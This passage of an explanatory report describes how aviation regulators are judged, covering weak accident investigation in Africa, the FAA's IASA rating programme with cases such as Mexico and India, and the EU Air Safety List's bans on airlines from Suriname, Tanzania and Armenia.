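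With only seven accidents, the exact rates are very uncertain, but Africa's excess in 2025 came mostly from airlines that made about 30 per cent of its flights. The members also hold certificates from African authorities, so a weak average score for the continent does not mean that every airline there is unsafe. The difference between members and other airlines has more than one possible explanation. Large airlines may maintain high standards with little help from a regulator, perhaps because insurers, lessors and foreign authorities demand them, while small airlines may take shortcuts that only a good inspector would catch. Or the members may come from the African countries with the best regulators.

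### Unfinished investigations

Accident investigation provides more direct evidence of states failing in their duties. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens must investigate it. IATA found final reports on only 7 of the 37 accidents that happened in Africa in 2019–2023, a completion rate of 19 per cent, compared with 63 per cent worldwide. Both of ICAO's African regions had low rates, with 4 reports on 18 accidents in western and central Africa and 3 on 19 in eastern and southern Africa.

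Lack of money and staff can explain why a crash still has no report years later, while old aircraft, mountains and storms may explain only the crash itself. ICAO found that many states lack adequate investigation laws and procedures, as well as the people and funds to carry out investigations. Accident investigation is the weakest of ICAO's eight audit areas worldwide, at about 56 per cent. The average is about 44 per cent in eastern and southern Africa and 50 per cent in western and central Africa.

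An unfinished accident report does not prove that the same government failed to inspect the airline beforehand, because the airline may come from another country and investigation is separate from licensing and inspection. Completion rates also predict safety poorly across regions. States in the Commonwealth of Independent States completed 81 per cent of their reports, the highest share of any region, yet the region's airlines had the second-highest accident rate in 2021–2025.

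The missing reports also make it harder to explain the accidents. An investigator can establish whether a crew skipped training, whether a mechanic signed for work that nobody did, and whether the regulator knew. Without those findings, IATA often has to classify a crash as "other end state", a category it uses mainly when information is insufficient. Africa has the most accidents per flight, and its airlines account for most of the accidents in that category since 2018, so less is known about the causes of accidents there than in any other region.

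### The share due to oversight

From 2021 to 2025, African airlines had 8.1 more accidents per million flights than the world average. Their greater use of turboprops explains about 0.9 of these, and older aircraft, airports, terrain, weather, management and oversight together account for the other 7.2. Weak oversight cannot explain all of that remainder, since even airlines with strong regulators at home have faced much higher risks when flying to poorer countries. There is also no sound basis for estimating the minimum share due to oversight, because no study has separated the effect of inspections from that of everything else a capable government provides.

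It is reasonably certain that neither chance nor the mix of jets and turboprops is the main reason for Africa's high rate. Weak oversight probably contributes. Countries that comply more closely with ICAO's standards have fewer deaths, even after adjusting for wealth, and there is a plausible mechanism, since a known fault can remain if the authority cannot make the airline correct it. It is unknown whether weak oversight accounts for a tenth of the gap or more than half.

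## How does the United States rate other countries' aviation regulators?

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign airlines' home regulators to help decide which airlines to admit, although governments don't know how much weak oversight adds to the risk. Its International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme places regulators that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and those that don't in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

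### Origins

On 25 January 1990 Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Histories of IASA often begin with this crash and with press reports about unsafe foreign airlines. The FAA mentions neither in its overview of the programme. It says that its staff began looking for a way to address "foreign air transportation safety concerns" in mid-1991, and that the programme formally started on 24 August 1992.

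The early assessments found that two-thirds of the authorities examined were not fully meeting their oversight obligations. IASA covers only countries whose airlines serve or want to serve the American market, so this figure does not describe regulators worldwide. But it meant that many Americans were flying on airlines whose regulators fell short. On 8 September 1994 the FAA began publishing its results so that travellers could see whether a foreign airline's home authority met international standards.

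### How an assessment works

The FAA's first assessment of a country usually begins when one of the country's airlines applies to the US Department of Transportation for a permit to fly to the United States. The department then asks the FAA whether the country's regulator can certify and supervise international airlines.

A plan to codeshare with an American airline also brings a country into the programme. In a codeshare, one airline sells seats on another airline's flight under its own name and flight number, so a passenger may book with an American company and board a foreign aircraft. Some countries have also entered the programme through applications to fly charters.

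The FAA has no fixed timetable for reassessing countries that already have a rating. It may reassess a country whenever it has reason to believe that the country no longer meets the minimum. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal, the FAA described how it chooses which Category 1 countries to reassess. It reviews the risk in each country on its list at least once a year. Warning signs include poor ICAO audit results, safety problems the authority has not resolved, bad results from inspections of parked aircraft, and a long time since the last assessment.

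Before a visit, the FAA asks the authority to complete a checklist of ICAO standards, grouped under the eight critical elements of oversight. The standards come from the three annexes to the Chicago Convention that cover crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. This makes IASA narrower than an ICAO audit, which also covers airports, air traffic control and accident investigation.

The visit normally lasts a week. The team has a leader, an aviation lawyer, and specialists in flight operations and maintenance. They go through the checklist with local officials and examine a sample of the authority's records, asking further questions where something is missing. For example, if the national rules require regular inspections of every airline, the team can ask to see the reports. The FAA can also use other reliable information to supplement or replace a visit.

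After returning to the United States, the team writes a report, which the FAA shares with the foreign authority. If the authority has failed to meet any standard, the FAA calls for "final discussions", in which the two sides review each finding and the action taken on it, record whether it is still open, and sign the record. An authority can fall short of a standard during the visit and still keep Category 1 by correcting the problems in time. If it remains non-compliant in any of the eight elements, the FAA places it in Category 2.

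These steps can take months. The FAA visited Costa Rica in October 2018 and announced the downgrade in May 2019, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica does not comply with International Civil Aviation Organization safety standards* (2019). A Category 2 authority can request a new assessment, usually by showing what it has done to fix the problems the FAA found. Costa Rica regained Category 1 in February 2021, after further assessments in 2020.

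### Why the FAA judges the regulator

The team usually visits at least one airline, but only to check how it works with its regulator. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013), the visit is not meant to assess the airline itself.

Rating regulators rather than individual airlines follows from the Chicago Convention, which makes the state of the operator responsible for its airlines. It is also practical, because a few visitors could not judge the training and maintenance of every airline in a week, and their conclusions would become outdated as airlines bought aircraft or changed managers. A competent local authority can follow those changes all year.

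The drawback is that a Category 2 rating restricts all of a country's airlines, even well-run ones, because of a poor regulator. This matters in Africa, for example, where accident rates differ greatly among airlines. A Category 1 rating also does not show that any particular airline is safe.

### What Category 2 prevents

The table summarises the restrictions in the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* and its 2013 policy.

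| Type of service | Effect of a Category 2 rating |
|---|---|
| The country's existing flights to the United States | They may continue at current levels, under closer FAA surveillance. |
| Additional flights or new routes to the United States | The country's airlines may not start them with their own aircraft and crews. |
| A first service from a country with no US flights | The same prohibition applies. |
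| New codeshares that put a US airline's code on the country's flights | The airlines may not start them. |
| Domestic flights and flights to third countries | The rating does not apply. |

An airline can avoid the ban on new services by wet-leasing, which means hiring an aircraft together with its crew. The aircraft and crew must come from an American airline, or from one in a Category 1 country that has permission to fly its own aircraft to the United States. For example, a Bangladeshi airline could open a route to New York with an aircraft and crew from a Spanish airline that has this permission. The exception makes sense because a regulator that the FAA accepts would still supervise the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

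According to the FAA's programme overview, which cites a 1995 notice, a downgrade limits existing codeshares to their level at the time of the assessment. But when the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, it announced that US airlines could no longer sell any seats under their own codes on Mexican airlines' flights. The Mexican case is the better guide to current practice because it is more recent and involved an actual decision.

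How much a downgrade hurts a country depends on how much business its airlines do with the United States. Costa Rica's downgrade did not affect American airlines or stop other countries' airlines from flying there. It mainly hurt the country's reputation, according to The Tico Times' *FAA restores Costa Rica's top aviation safety rating* (2021).

### Mexico, 2021–2023

Mexico's airlines had more at stake because the United States is their neighbour and a major market. On 25 May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 after reassessing its regulator, the Federal Civil Aviation Agency (AFAC, from its Spanish name). According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could continue their existing services to the United States but not open new ones. The FAA also said it would check those flights more closely.

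A Mexican airline with two daily flights from Mexico City to Houston, for example, could keep both but could not add a third or start flying from Monterrey to Denver. American airlines could do either, because Category 2 restricts only the airlines that the downgraded authority supervises. The timing made this worse for Mexican airlines, because the industry was rebuilding its schedules after the first year of the pandemic and American competitors could take the new traffic.

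Mexican airlines could still operate the flights that lost their codeshares, but travellers booking through an American airline's website would no longer find them under its code. The Mexican airlines therefore lost a source of passengers, and their American partners lost sales.

The restrictions lasted about 28 months. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023, as AviTrader reported. The two ratings do not show which of the eight elements Mexico had failed or how close it had been to passing.

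Less than three years later, FAA assessors returned to question AFAC's officials and review their evidence from 10 to 14 August 2026, according to LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026). Unnamed sources told El Financiero that Mexico was doing badly on English, staffing and budget (*EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC*, 2026). In October, El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reported that Mexico would keep its rating for now but had to resolve 21 findings before a final verdict in February 2027.

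El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) reports that American auditors are due to review those findings on 16–18 December. It also reports an admission that failings in these audits have recurred for 15 years. If so, Mexico corrected enough to regain its rating in 2023 without fixing the underlying weaknesses. This is hard to check because AFAC has withheld the American audits for five years on national security grounds (El Financiero, *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?*, 2026). Without them, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the 21 findings repeat those of 2021 or are mostly new and minor.

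### How the rules have changed

The FAA has revised the programme several times, mostly to change what the ratings mean and how long they last.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 September 1994 | The FAA begins publishing results, using three categories. |
| 31 October 1995 | The Department of Transportation clarifies how a poor rating limits an airline's requests for more services. |
| 25 May 2000 | The FAA merges Category 3 into Category 2. |
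| 8 March 2013 | The FAA decides to remove countries from the list after four years of inactivity. |
| 28 September 2022 | The FAA introduces restrictions that begin before a reassessment and shortens the inactivity period to two years. |
| 16 August 2024 | The FAA suspends the 2022 policy and proposes a replacement. |

Under the original scale, Category 2 meant "conditional" and Category 3 meant "unacceptable". Since the two categories were merged in 2000, a regulator that narrowly misses the standard has had the same rating as one that barely functions.

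The 2013 policy dealt with outdated information by removing inactive countries from the FAA's list of ratings. A country counts as inactive if none of its airlines flies to the United States or codeshares with an American airline, and its regulator has no significant contact with the FAA. After a country is removed, its regulator must pass a full new assessment before its airlines can start flying their own aircraft to the United States or carrying American airlines' codes.

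Under the 2022 policy, flights and codeshares would have been frozen at their current levels as soon as the FAA told a Category 1 authority that it had safety concerns and planned to reassess it. The FAA would also have stopped accepting certain approvals from that authority under bilateral safety agreements. These measures would have given passengers some protection in the months before the FAA reached a decision, but they would also have restricted airlines before anyone had established that the authority had failed to meet standards.

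The FAA suspended this policy less than two years later, citing "inquiries and questions" about the changes, and returned to the 2013 rules. Its proposed replacement would drop the automatic freeze and instead add an asterisk to a country's Category 1 rating during a reassessment prompted by signs of risk. The asterisk would warn travellers without restricting flights, but the FAA could still act immediately on a known danger.

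Under the proposal, the final discussions could start no earlier than 15 days after the foreign authority received the written findings, and the FAA would have to request and begin them within 90 days of notifying the authority of a failure. The proposal would also restore the two-year inactivity period, and the FAA would give failing authorities an outline for a plan to correct their problems.

The comment period closed on 16 September 2024, but it is unclear whether the FAA has adopted a final policy. The new asterisk does not appear to be in use. Press reports on the 2026 reassessments of Mexico and India describe both countries simply as Category 1. The FAA's results page dated from April 2025, according to EconoTimes' *FAA’s Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026), so it could not have shown that either reassessment was under way.

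### The current list

The FAA's latest list, dated 18 April 2025, has 84 entries. Eighty are in Category 1. The four in Category 2 are Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states.

Thailand did not regain its Category 1 rating until 2025. In 2017, its government had aimed to regain it by 2018, according to Shepardson (2025) in *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*.

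About 95 per cent of entries are now in Category 1, compared with one-third of the authorities in the early assessments. In 2022 the FAA cited a figure of 90 per cent as broad evidence that IASA worked. Some regulators have certainly improved, but countries can also leave Category 2 by leaving the list. In February 2021, Category 2 included Bangladesh, Curaçao, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Thailand and Venezuela. By April 2025 Malaysia and Thailand had moved up, while Curaçao, Ghana and Pakistan no longer appeared. If those three had stayed on the list in Category 2, 80 of 87 entries, or 92 per cent, would have been in Category 1. Their removal therefore accounts for a small part of the improvement since the 1990s but a larger part of the recent rise.

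The list also covers fewer than half of ICAO's member states. It includes only seven African countries, all in Category 1: Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Nigeria is absent despite its high ICAO score, and so are most of the African countries with weak regulators. Countries that are not on the list have no current rating, which is different from failing. The programme therefore has little direct effect on the small domestic airlines that probably account for much of Africa's accident rate.

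The FAA and ICAO can reach different conclusions about the same country. At the end of 2024, Ecuador had an unresolved significant safety concern from ICAO, but the FAA still listed it in Category 1 four months later. The two judgements may be compatible if ICAO's concern was about something that IASA does not cover, such as airports. Otherwise, at least one was out of date or wrong.

### Kazakhstan and India in 2026

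Kazakhstan is seeking its first Category 1 rating because its largest airline, Air Astana, has applied to fly to the United States. FAA experts assessed the country's regulator from 21 to 25 September 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Completes Key Aviation Safety Review Ahead of Potential US Flights* (Birbayeva, 2026). They reviewed Kazakhstan's aviation laws and its capacity to enforce them, spent a day at Air Astana, and then briefed officials on their preliminary findings.

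Kazakhstan's government described those findings as positive, with strong results in several areas. This account comes from the government being assessed, and a good preliminary report does not rule out a failure in one of the eight elements. The FAA still had to send formal notification and hold final discussions. Officials expected the final report in November, but Kazakhstan was still seeking the rating on 19 November, according to Omirgazy's *Kazakhstan Targets First Direct Flights to US by End of 2027* (2026). A country can pass its first assessment, as Bahrain did when it entered the programme directly in Category 1 in November 2024, according to the FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024).

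Even with Category 1, Air Astana would need suitable aircraft and trained crews before it could start the route. Its first Boeing 787 is registered as EI-KZA, according to *Kazakhstan Eyes Direct Flights to New York in 2027* (Birbayeva, 2026). EI is Ireland's prefix, so Kazakhstan would be the state of the operator and Ireland the state of registry. Ireland is already in Category 1, and the FAA is assessing only Kazakhstan's side of that arrangement.

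The FAA's assessment of India ran from 16 to 20 November 2026 and covered aircraft operations, airworthiness and crew licensing. The FAA team briefed senior officials of the Indian regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, but no result is public. The final result will not come for at least a few months, according to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026). India keeps its Category 1 rating in the meantime.

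The FAA has downgraded India before, in January 2014, and restored its Category 1 rating in 2015. According to IANS's *FAA to audit India's aviation safety oversight framework this week* (2026), Air India is now the only Indian airline with direct flights to the United States. A new downgrade would therefore limit Air India's growth first. It would also prevent other Indian airlines from starting US services with their own aircraft and crews.

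India's aviation regulator inspected the country's airlines before the American assessors arrived. It audited IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet and reported serious findings at top airlines, according to Hindustan Times' *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* (2026). This suggests that an upcoming assessment can prompt a regulator to act, but it does not show whether the inspections will remain as thorough afterward.

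### Criticisms and the FAA's replies

Because the rating has only two values, it does not distinguish between a missing training programme and a regulator that cannot stop a dangerous airline, and a country that corrects seven failures out of eight gets no credit. But a single threshold is easy to apply to airlines' permits, and it puts more pressure on an authority to correct every failure. In 2013 the FAA tried to clarify the ratings by stressing that they apply only to flights to and from the United States and to flights carrying US airlines' codes. The proposed asterisk would add a warning, but it would not measure how serious a country's problems were.

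The age of the assessments is a more serious weakness. Costa Rica held Category 1 from 1996 until 2019. The FAA's last two visits to India were five years apart, and it took nearly 18 months, from October 2021 to April 2023, to confirm the result of the earlier one. The FAA has said that assessment information becomes unreliable after two years without significant safety contact.

The FAA defends the long gaps between its visits by saying that it stays in contact with foreign regulators in the meantime. A foreign airline that flies its own aircraft to the United States needs operating conditions issued by the FAA, which must keep in regular contact with the airline's regulator about them. The FAA also audits codeshares and reviews each country's risks every year. These checks make a long gap less worrying, but they focus on a few internationally active airlines and cannot replace a systematic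 review of the regulator's staff and records. ICAO's audits do not make up for this either, because the FAA considers ICAO information of limited value after two years, and most countries' audit results are older than that.

The ratings are harder to trust because the public sees only the category, while the full report goes to the foreign authority and US officials. When the FAA downgraded Russia, it gave no specific reasons beyond the failure to meet ICAO standards, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. ICAO's safety concern about Russian aircraft registrations supports the low rating, but travellers cannot usually make such a comparison. The FAA publishes its checklist of questions, but not each country's answers.

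Diplomatic pressure is also a risk, because a downgrade is a public judgement on another government and can harm its airlines. The FAA acknowledged this indirectly in 2022, when it argued that the early restrictions would give "freedom from external pressures to delay" its safety work, though it did not identify the source of the pressure. American politics could also influence which countries the FAA reassesses, because the agency considers inquiries from Congress and Department of Transportation priorities when choosing them.

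The FAA has downgraded countries that are friendly with the United States. Israel, a close ally, spent four years in Category 2 before regaining Category 1 in November 2012 (Claims Journal, 2012). Mexico and India have also lost Category 1 despite their importance to the United States. However, these cases do not show how often pressure has delayed or prevented a downgrade.

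## How does the European Union decide which foreign airlines to ban?

The European Commission can ban one foreign airline, or every airline that a country certifies, from flying to, from or over the European Union. A full ban stops existing flights as well as new ones, so it is harsher than the FAA's Category 2, which lets a country's airlines keep their existing flights to the United States. The Commission publishes its bans in the EU Air Safety List, which included 154 banned airlines in June 2026.

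### The crashes of 2004 and 2005

On 3 January 2004 a Boeing 737 of Flash Airlines, an Egyptian charter company, crashed into the Red Sea just after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned the airline in 2002 because of safety problems, but neighbouring France still let it in, and its passengers had no easy way of learning about the Swiss ban. Investigators disagreed about the cause of the crash, so it is unclear whether the problems the Swiss had found led to it.

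Two more crashes followed in August 2005. A Helios Airways jet crashed in Greece, killing 121 people. Helios was a Cypriot airline, so an EU member state was responsible for overseeing it. Two days later, a West Caribbean Airways jet crashed in Venezuela, killing 160 people, nearly all of them from the French island of Martinique.

The European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* on 14 December 2005, four months after the August crashes. Its preamble, which mentions none of the accidents, describes gaps that separate national bans had left open. An airline with no right to fly to a member state could still get there if a company with that right leased its aircraft, with or without the crew. Passengers also often bought a ticket from one airline and flew on another, with no legal right to know which.

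Under the regulation, every member state must enforce the same bans, including against leased aircraft. When a passenger books, the ticket seller must name the airline that will operate the flight, and must tell the passenger if that airline changes.

The European Commission built the first list, published in March 2006, from bans that member states already had in place. Each government had to report its bans and the reasons for them, and the Commission then judged each case against common criteria. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 474/2006* (2006) states that one of the airlines, Air Bangladesh, had failed to answer a German enquiry adequately and in time.

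### The criteria

An annex to Regulation 2111/2005 sets out three kinds of evidence that can justify a ban:

- Serious safety problems at the airline. The evidence may come from ramp inspections, which are short checks of an aircraft, its crew and its documents between flights. It may also come from accidents that point to systemic faults, or from another country's ban.
- The airline's inability or unwillingness to correct its problems. It may ignore a regulator's questions, for example, or submit a plan that would not solve them.
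- The inability or unwillingness of the responsible authorities to act. ICAO audits count here, as does the state of registry's ability to oversee the aircraft.

The Commission must decide each case "according to the merits", and the annex has no points system or minimum audit score. This gives it more discretion than the FAA has under its pass-or-fail test. The Commission can consider how serious a problem is, but outsiders cannot easily predict its decisions or check that it treats similar countries alike.

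Like the FAA, the Commission looks at enforcement as well as written rules. It measures airlines against ICAO's standards rather than the EU's sometimes stricter rules, according to a Commission explanation republished by EUbusiness.

The Commission and the national experts who advise it also use FAA findings and ICAO audits as evidence. This saves work, but a bad ICAO audit can count against a country twice, once directly and once through an FAA downgrade based on the same audit.

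Since 2023 the annex has also set out the evidence that can support removal from the list. Airlines may need to show that they have made lasting corrections to their faults. Their regulator may need to show that it has recertified them with proper records, and that it inspects them and enforces the rules. Agence Europe's *European Commission has only twice amended regulatory framework* reported that the Commission had used its power to amend the framework only twice since 2006.

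### Bans on airlines and bans on countries

The list has two parts. Annex A contains full bans and Annex B contains restrictions.

| Type of listing | Airlines covered | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ban (Annex A) | One named airline | It may not fly to, from, within or over the EU. | Iraqi Airways |
| Country-wide ban (Annex A) | All airlines the country certifies | The same prohibition applies to each of them. | Nepal |
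| Restriction (Annex B) | One named airline | It may fly to the EU only under set conditions. | Iran Air, with specific aircraft types |

According to the European Commission, a country-wide ban also covers airlines not named on the list, because the Commission may not know about all of them. Otherwise, a company could escape the ban by getting a new certificate under another name from the same weak authority.

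The Commission can exempt individual airlines from a ban on their country's carriers. For example, it bans all but two Angolan airlines from flying to the EU. Without an exemption, a well-run airline must wait for its regulator to improve before it can fly there.

As under the American system, a banned airline can still sell flights to Europe if it wet-leases an aircraft and crew from an airline that is not banned. The aircraft may carry the banned airline's branding, so passengers cannot tell from the paintwork which airline is operating the flight.

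### From evidence to a ban

Member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must send the Commission any information relevant to the list. The Commission must consider at least every three months whether the list needs updating. It can act on its own initiative or at a member state's request.

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (2023), the European Commission normally consults the foreign regulator first, by letter, in meetings or during a visit. It must also give the airline the main facts behind a proposed ban and 10 working days to comment in writing. If the ban would cover several airlines from one country, the Commission can meet this duty by sending the facts to their regulator. An airline may therefore have to rely for its warning on the regulator whose failings put it at risk of a ban.

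The airline can also ask for a hearing before the EU Air Safety Committee, made up of safety experts from the member states. The Commission chairs the committee, which normally meets two or three times a year. The committee gives an opinion on the Commission's proposal. Under the EU's general rules for such committees, a qualified majority against an ordinary update blocks it. The Commission then adopts the update as a regulation and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. The June 2025 update came into force two days after it was adopted.

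Two emergency procedures are faster:

- A member state can immediately ban an airline from its own territory. It must tell the Commission at once and ask it to update the common list.
- If a member state's measures have not resolved a serious risk, the Commission can impose a provisional ban without first disclosing its evidence to the airline. It must take the matter to the committee within 10 working days, and then confirm, change, extend or withdraw the ban.

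A member state can also keep a national ban on an airline that the Commission has declined to list, but only for a safety problem that specifically affects that state. Bans can therefore still differ somewhat between countries, although the other governments now learn about them.

A banned airline normally has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Regulation 2111/2005 does not create an appeal body, and the court reviews whether the Commission acted lawfully without repeating the safety assessment. The ban usually stays in force in the meantime. For most airlines, the practical way off the list is to correct the problems and prove that they have done so.

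### Suriname and Tanzania, 2025

On 3 June 2025 the European Commission banned all airlines certified in Suriname and Tanzania. It had already banned Suriname's Blue Wing Airlines in 2010 and Air Tanzania in December 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025) gives the reasons for extending the bans.

European experts visited Suriname's regulator and three of its airlines in February 2025. Parliament had not amended the country's aviation law since 2002, and inspectors still lacked the legal power to enter airlines' premises and see their documents. ICAO had pointed this out in 2009. The regulator also had too few inspectors and no budget to train them regularly.

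The regulator recorded similar serious problems in the flight operations of all three airlines but let them keep flying without restrictions. Their maintenance departments kept using tools with expired calibration certificates and failing to separate unserviceable parts, although inspectors had noted both problems repeatedly over the years. This is direct evidence that a weak authority can leave known faults uncorrected, but it does not show how many accidents result.

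The committee heard the regulator and two airlines on 14 May. Blue Wing sent a commercial representative and a legal adviser, who could not answer the committee's technical questions. The team had visited three airlines but not Surinam Airways, which flew to EU territory with EASA's authorisation. EASA had audited Surinam Airways separately at the same time and found similar faults, which Suriname's inspectors should have caught.

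The team visited Tanzania's regulator and two airlines, Precision Air and Coastal Air, in December 2024. The regulator had issued certificates of airworthiness without enough assurance that the aircraft met the requirements. Precision Air's pilot training lacked some essential modules, including one on recovering from an unusual attitude. At Coastal Air, data-entry errors had produced the wrong intervals between maintenance checks.

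Tanzania's regulator attended the hearing on 13 May, but no Tanzanian airline did. The European Commission considered the regulator's account of how many problems it had solved "highly unrealistic". For example, the regulator had treated its shortage of qualified staff as resolved because it had a recruitment plan, although new inspectors would need training before they could work.

The team had found Precision Air's maintenance organisation satisfactory overall, but the country-wide ban covered it too. The ban seems to have had effects in Tanzania, where it has no legal force. According to ch-aviation's *Tanzania ends temporary measures after EU air ban*, the regulator introduced temporary measures to preserve air connections and later decided to withdraw them.

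### Armenia's attempt to leave the list

The Commission banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020. In December 2024 Armenia sent a detailed plan for correcting the problems that European experts had found during a visit in 2020. The Commission welcomed the plan but said it could not confirm the improvements from documents alone, so another team went to Armenia from 1 to 5 September 2025. The team concentrated on the Civil Aviation Committee, which is the regulator, and also visited two airlines, Armenia Airways and Shirak Avia.

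The visit confirmed some progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025). Armenia had written most of the necessary regulations, its airworthiness inspectors were competent, and maintenance at both airlines was satisfactory. The main weaknesses were in flight operations, where the regulator was still issuing approvals without making sure airlines met the standards.

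In one case, the aviation authority had approved an airline's trial of electronic flight bags, the tablets or similar devices that replace pilots' paper charts and manuals. Inspectors had completed the checklist even though the airline had not supplied essential information about the hardware, software or required tests.

The team made 58 observations. On 27 October Armenia submitted plans to address them, and on 19 November its officials told the EU Air Safety Committee that they had closed 31. They described the other 27 as procedural and asked the EU to lift the ban, offering a period of monitoring afterwards.

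The Commission refused in December for several reasons:

- It could not confirm that the 31 observations were closed. Armenia had relied on its own interpretation and not on evidence that it had solved the problems. At the hearing, its officials accepted that they might have to reassess several of them.
- Most of the plans did not properly explain why the problems had arisen, so they might recur.
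- Armenia played down important weaknesses, including inspectors with incomplete training and findings that the regulator had closed without any corrective action.

One of the team's examples shows why the causes matter. Armenian inspectors certifying a helicopter company checked the limits on pilots' working hours with a checklist meant for aeroplanes. Armenia had no national rules on those limits for helicopters. Repeating the check with a better checklist might settle that company's case, but the next helicopter company would face the same problem until Armenia wrote the rules.

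The observations included an organisation chart that did not match the actual reporting lines. That confusion could have practical consequences, because it was unclear who could ground an unsafe aircraft if both the chair and the deputy chair were absent. Shirak Avia had also miscalculated the reserve fuel its aircraft carried for unexpected delays or winds.

The EU has no pass mark, so Armenia could not have succeeded just by closing a certain share of the 58 observations. The Commission wanted evidence that Armenia's regulator could find and correct problems without European help, and the regulator had not provided it because it closed findings without fixing the problems. Armenia remained on the list in June 2026.

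Other countries have faced similar objections. Libya reported more than 100 audit missions to its airlines but gave too little detail about what the auditors found and how the airlines responded. In April 2025 the Commission and Iraq agreed that a visit planned for that September would be premature, because a new aviation law and other key reforms were unfinished.

### The list in June 2026

The Commission published its 48th update in June 2026. Its press release, republished as Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), divides the 154 banned airlines into three groups:

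- 126 airlines come from 16 countries with inadequate oversight. In Africa these are Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Congo (Brazzaville), Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Liberia, Libya, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone, Sudan and Tanzania. The others are Afghanistan, Armenia, Nepal and Suriname.
- 22 airlines come from Russia.
- The Commission banned six airlines individually: Air Express Algeria, Air Zimbabwe, Avior Airlines of Venezuela, Iran Aseman Airlines, Fly Baghdad and Iraqi Airways.

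Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo are subject to restrictions and do not count towards the 154.

The June update added Air Express Algeria and removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines after almost 20 years. No 49th update appears to have come out by 5 December 2026, so the June list is still current. The last two winter updates came out on 13 December 2024 and 9 December 2025, so another could follow soon.

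The table compares the June total with earlier ones. The 2009 figures come from a European Commission report summarised by Parltrack, a database of EU legislation. The 2024 figures come from the Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024), and the 2025 total comes from Passport News' *Partially Closed Skies* (2026).

| Date | Airlines under a full ban | Under country-wide bans | Countries | Other full bans |
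|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | at least 233 | at least 228 | 15 | 5 |
| December 2024 | 129 | 100 | 15 | 29, including 22 Russian |
| 2025, after the June bans | 169 | not given | 17 | not given |
| June 2026 | 154 | 126 | 16 | 28, including 22 Russian |

The number of banned airlines is a poor measure of how many countries have weak oversight. Between 2009 and 2026, the number of banned airlines fell by about a third, but the number of countries under a full ban rose from 15 to 16. The airline total depends mostly on how many companies hold certificates in those countries. Adding Suriname and Tanzania probably accounts for most of the increase of 40 airlines between December 2024 and 2025, and many of these companies may be very small.

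### Complaints of unfair treatment

African governments and airlines have complained that the EU treats them more harshly than others, protects European airlines from competition, and lists companies that never fly to Europe.

Twelve of the 16 countries under a full ban are African. This does not prove bias, because African regulators have lower ICAO scores on average and African airlines have more accidents. Forty of Africa's 54 countries also have no banned airlines, including all seven that the FAA rates Category 1. Algeria and Zimbabwe have one each.

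The Commission has a mixed record of treating countries with similar problems alike. At the end of 2024, ICAO had unresolved significant safety concerns about six states. By June 2026, the EU had banned all airlines from two of them, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Liberia, as well as 22 airlines from Russia and one from Zimbabwe. It had banned none from Bhutan or Ecuador. These differences may be justified, since ICAO's concerns need not involve airlines and some may have been resolved by then, but a critic could fairly ask the Commission to explain them.

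Algeria's regulator is one African regulator that the EU has treated leniently. An ICAO audit in February 2025 found serious weaknesses in its certification, its surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. At a hearing in May 2026, the regulator said it had carried out only 12 per cent of its corrective plans for flight operations, crew licensing and airworthiness. It also said that Air Express Algeria would finish correcting its faults in September, apparently unaware that the airline expected to need until the end of the year.

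In *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), the Polish text of the June regulation, the European Commission concluded that this contradiction damaged the regulator's credibility. But it banned only Air Express Algeria. The airline could not show that all its pilots had the required training, and it had flown medical evacuations to the EU without the necessary authorisation. Tanzania's regulator also had serious weaknesses, and the EU banned all Tanzanian airlines. One difference is that European experts had inspected Tanzania's regulator on site, while the reasons for the Algerian decision mention no such visit.

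In practice, the EU treats European airlines differently. According to a Commission explanation republished by EUbusiness, the rules apply to all airlines, whatever their nationality, but no EU airline is on the June 2026 list. In both 2025 regulations, the Commission reports only that member states took "certain corrective and enforcement measures" against EU airlines, without naming the airlines or the faults. The passages on Suriname and Tanzania run to dozens of paragraphs. The EU can defend the difference because EASA inspects member states' regulators and national authorities can act against their own airlines directly. Foreign governments might still resent the EU for describing their failures in public while keeping European ones private.

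The claim of commercial motives is harder to test. A ban can help European airlines by removing a competitor, and the governments represented on the committee may want to protect their own airlines. But the Commission publishes detailed safety reasons for its decisions, and the committee supported the June 2026 update unanimously. Most member states have little to gain from keeping out a small Surinamese or Tanzanian airline. In a survey that year, 75 per cent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence, although this doesn't show how officials decide.

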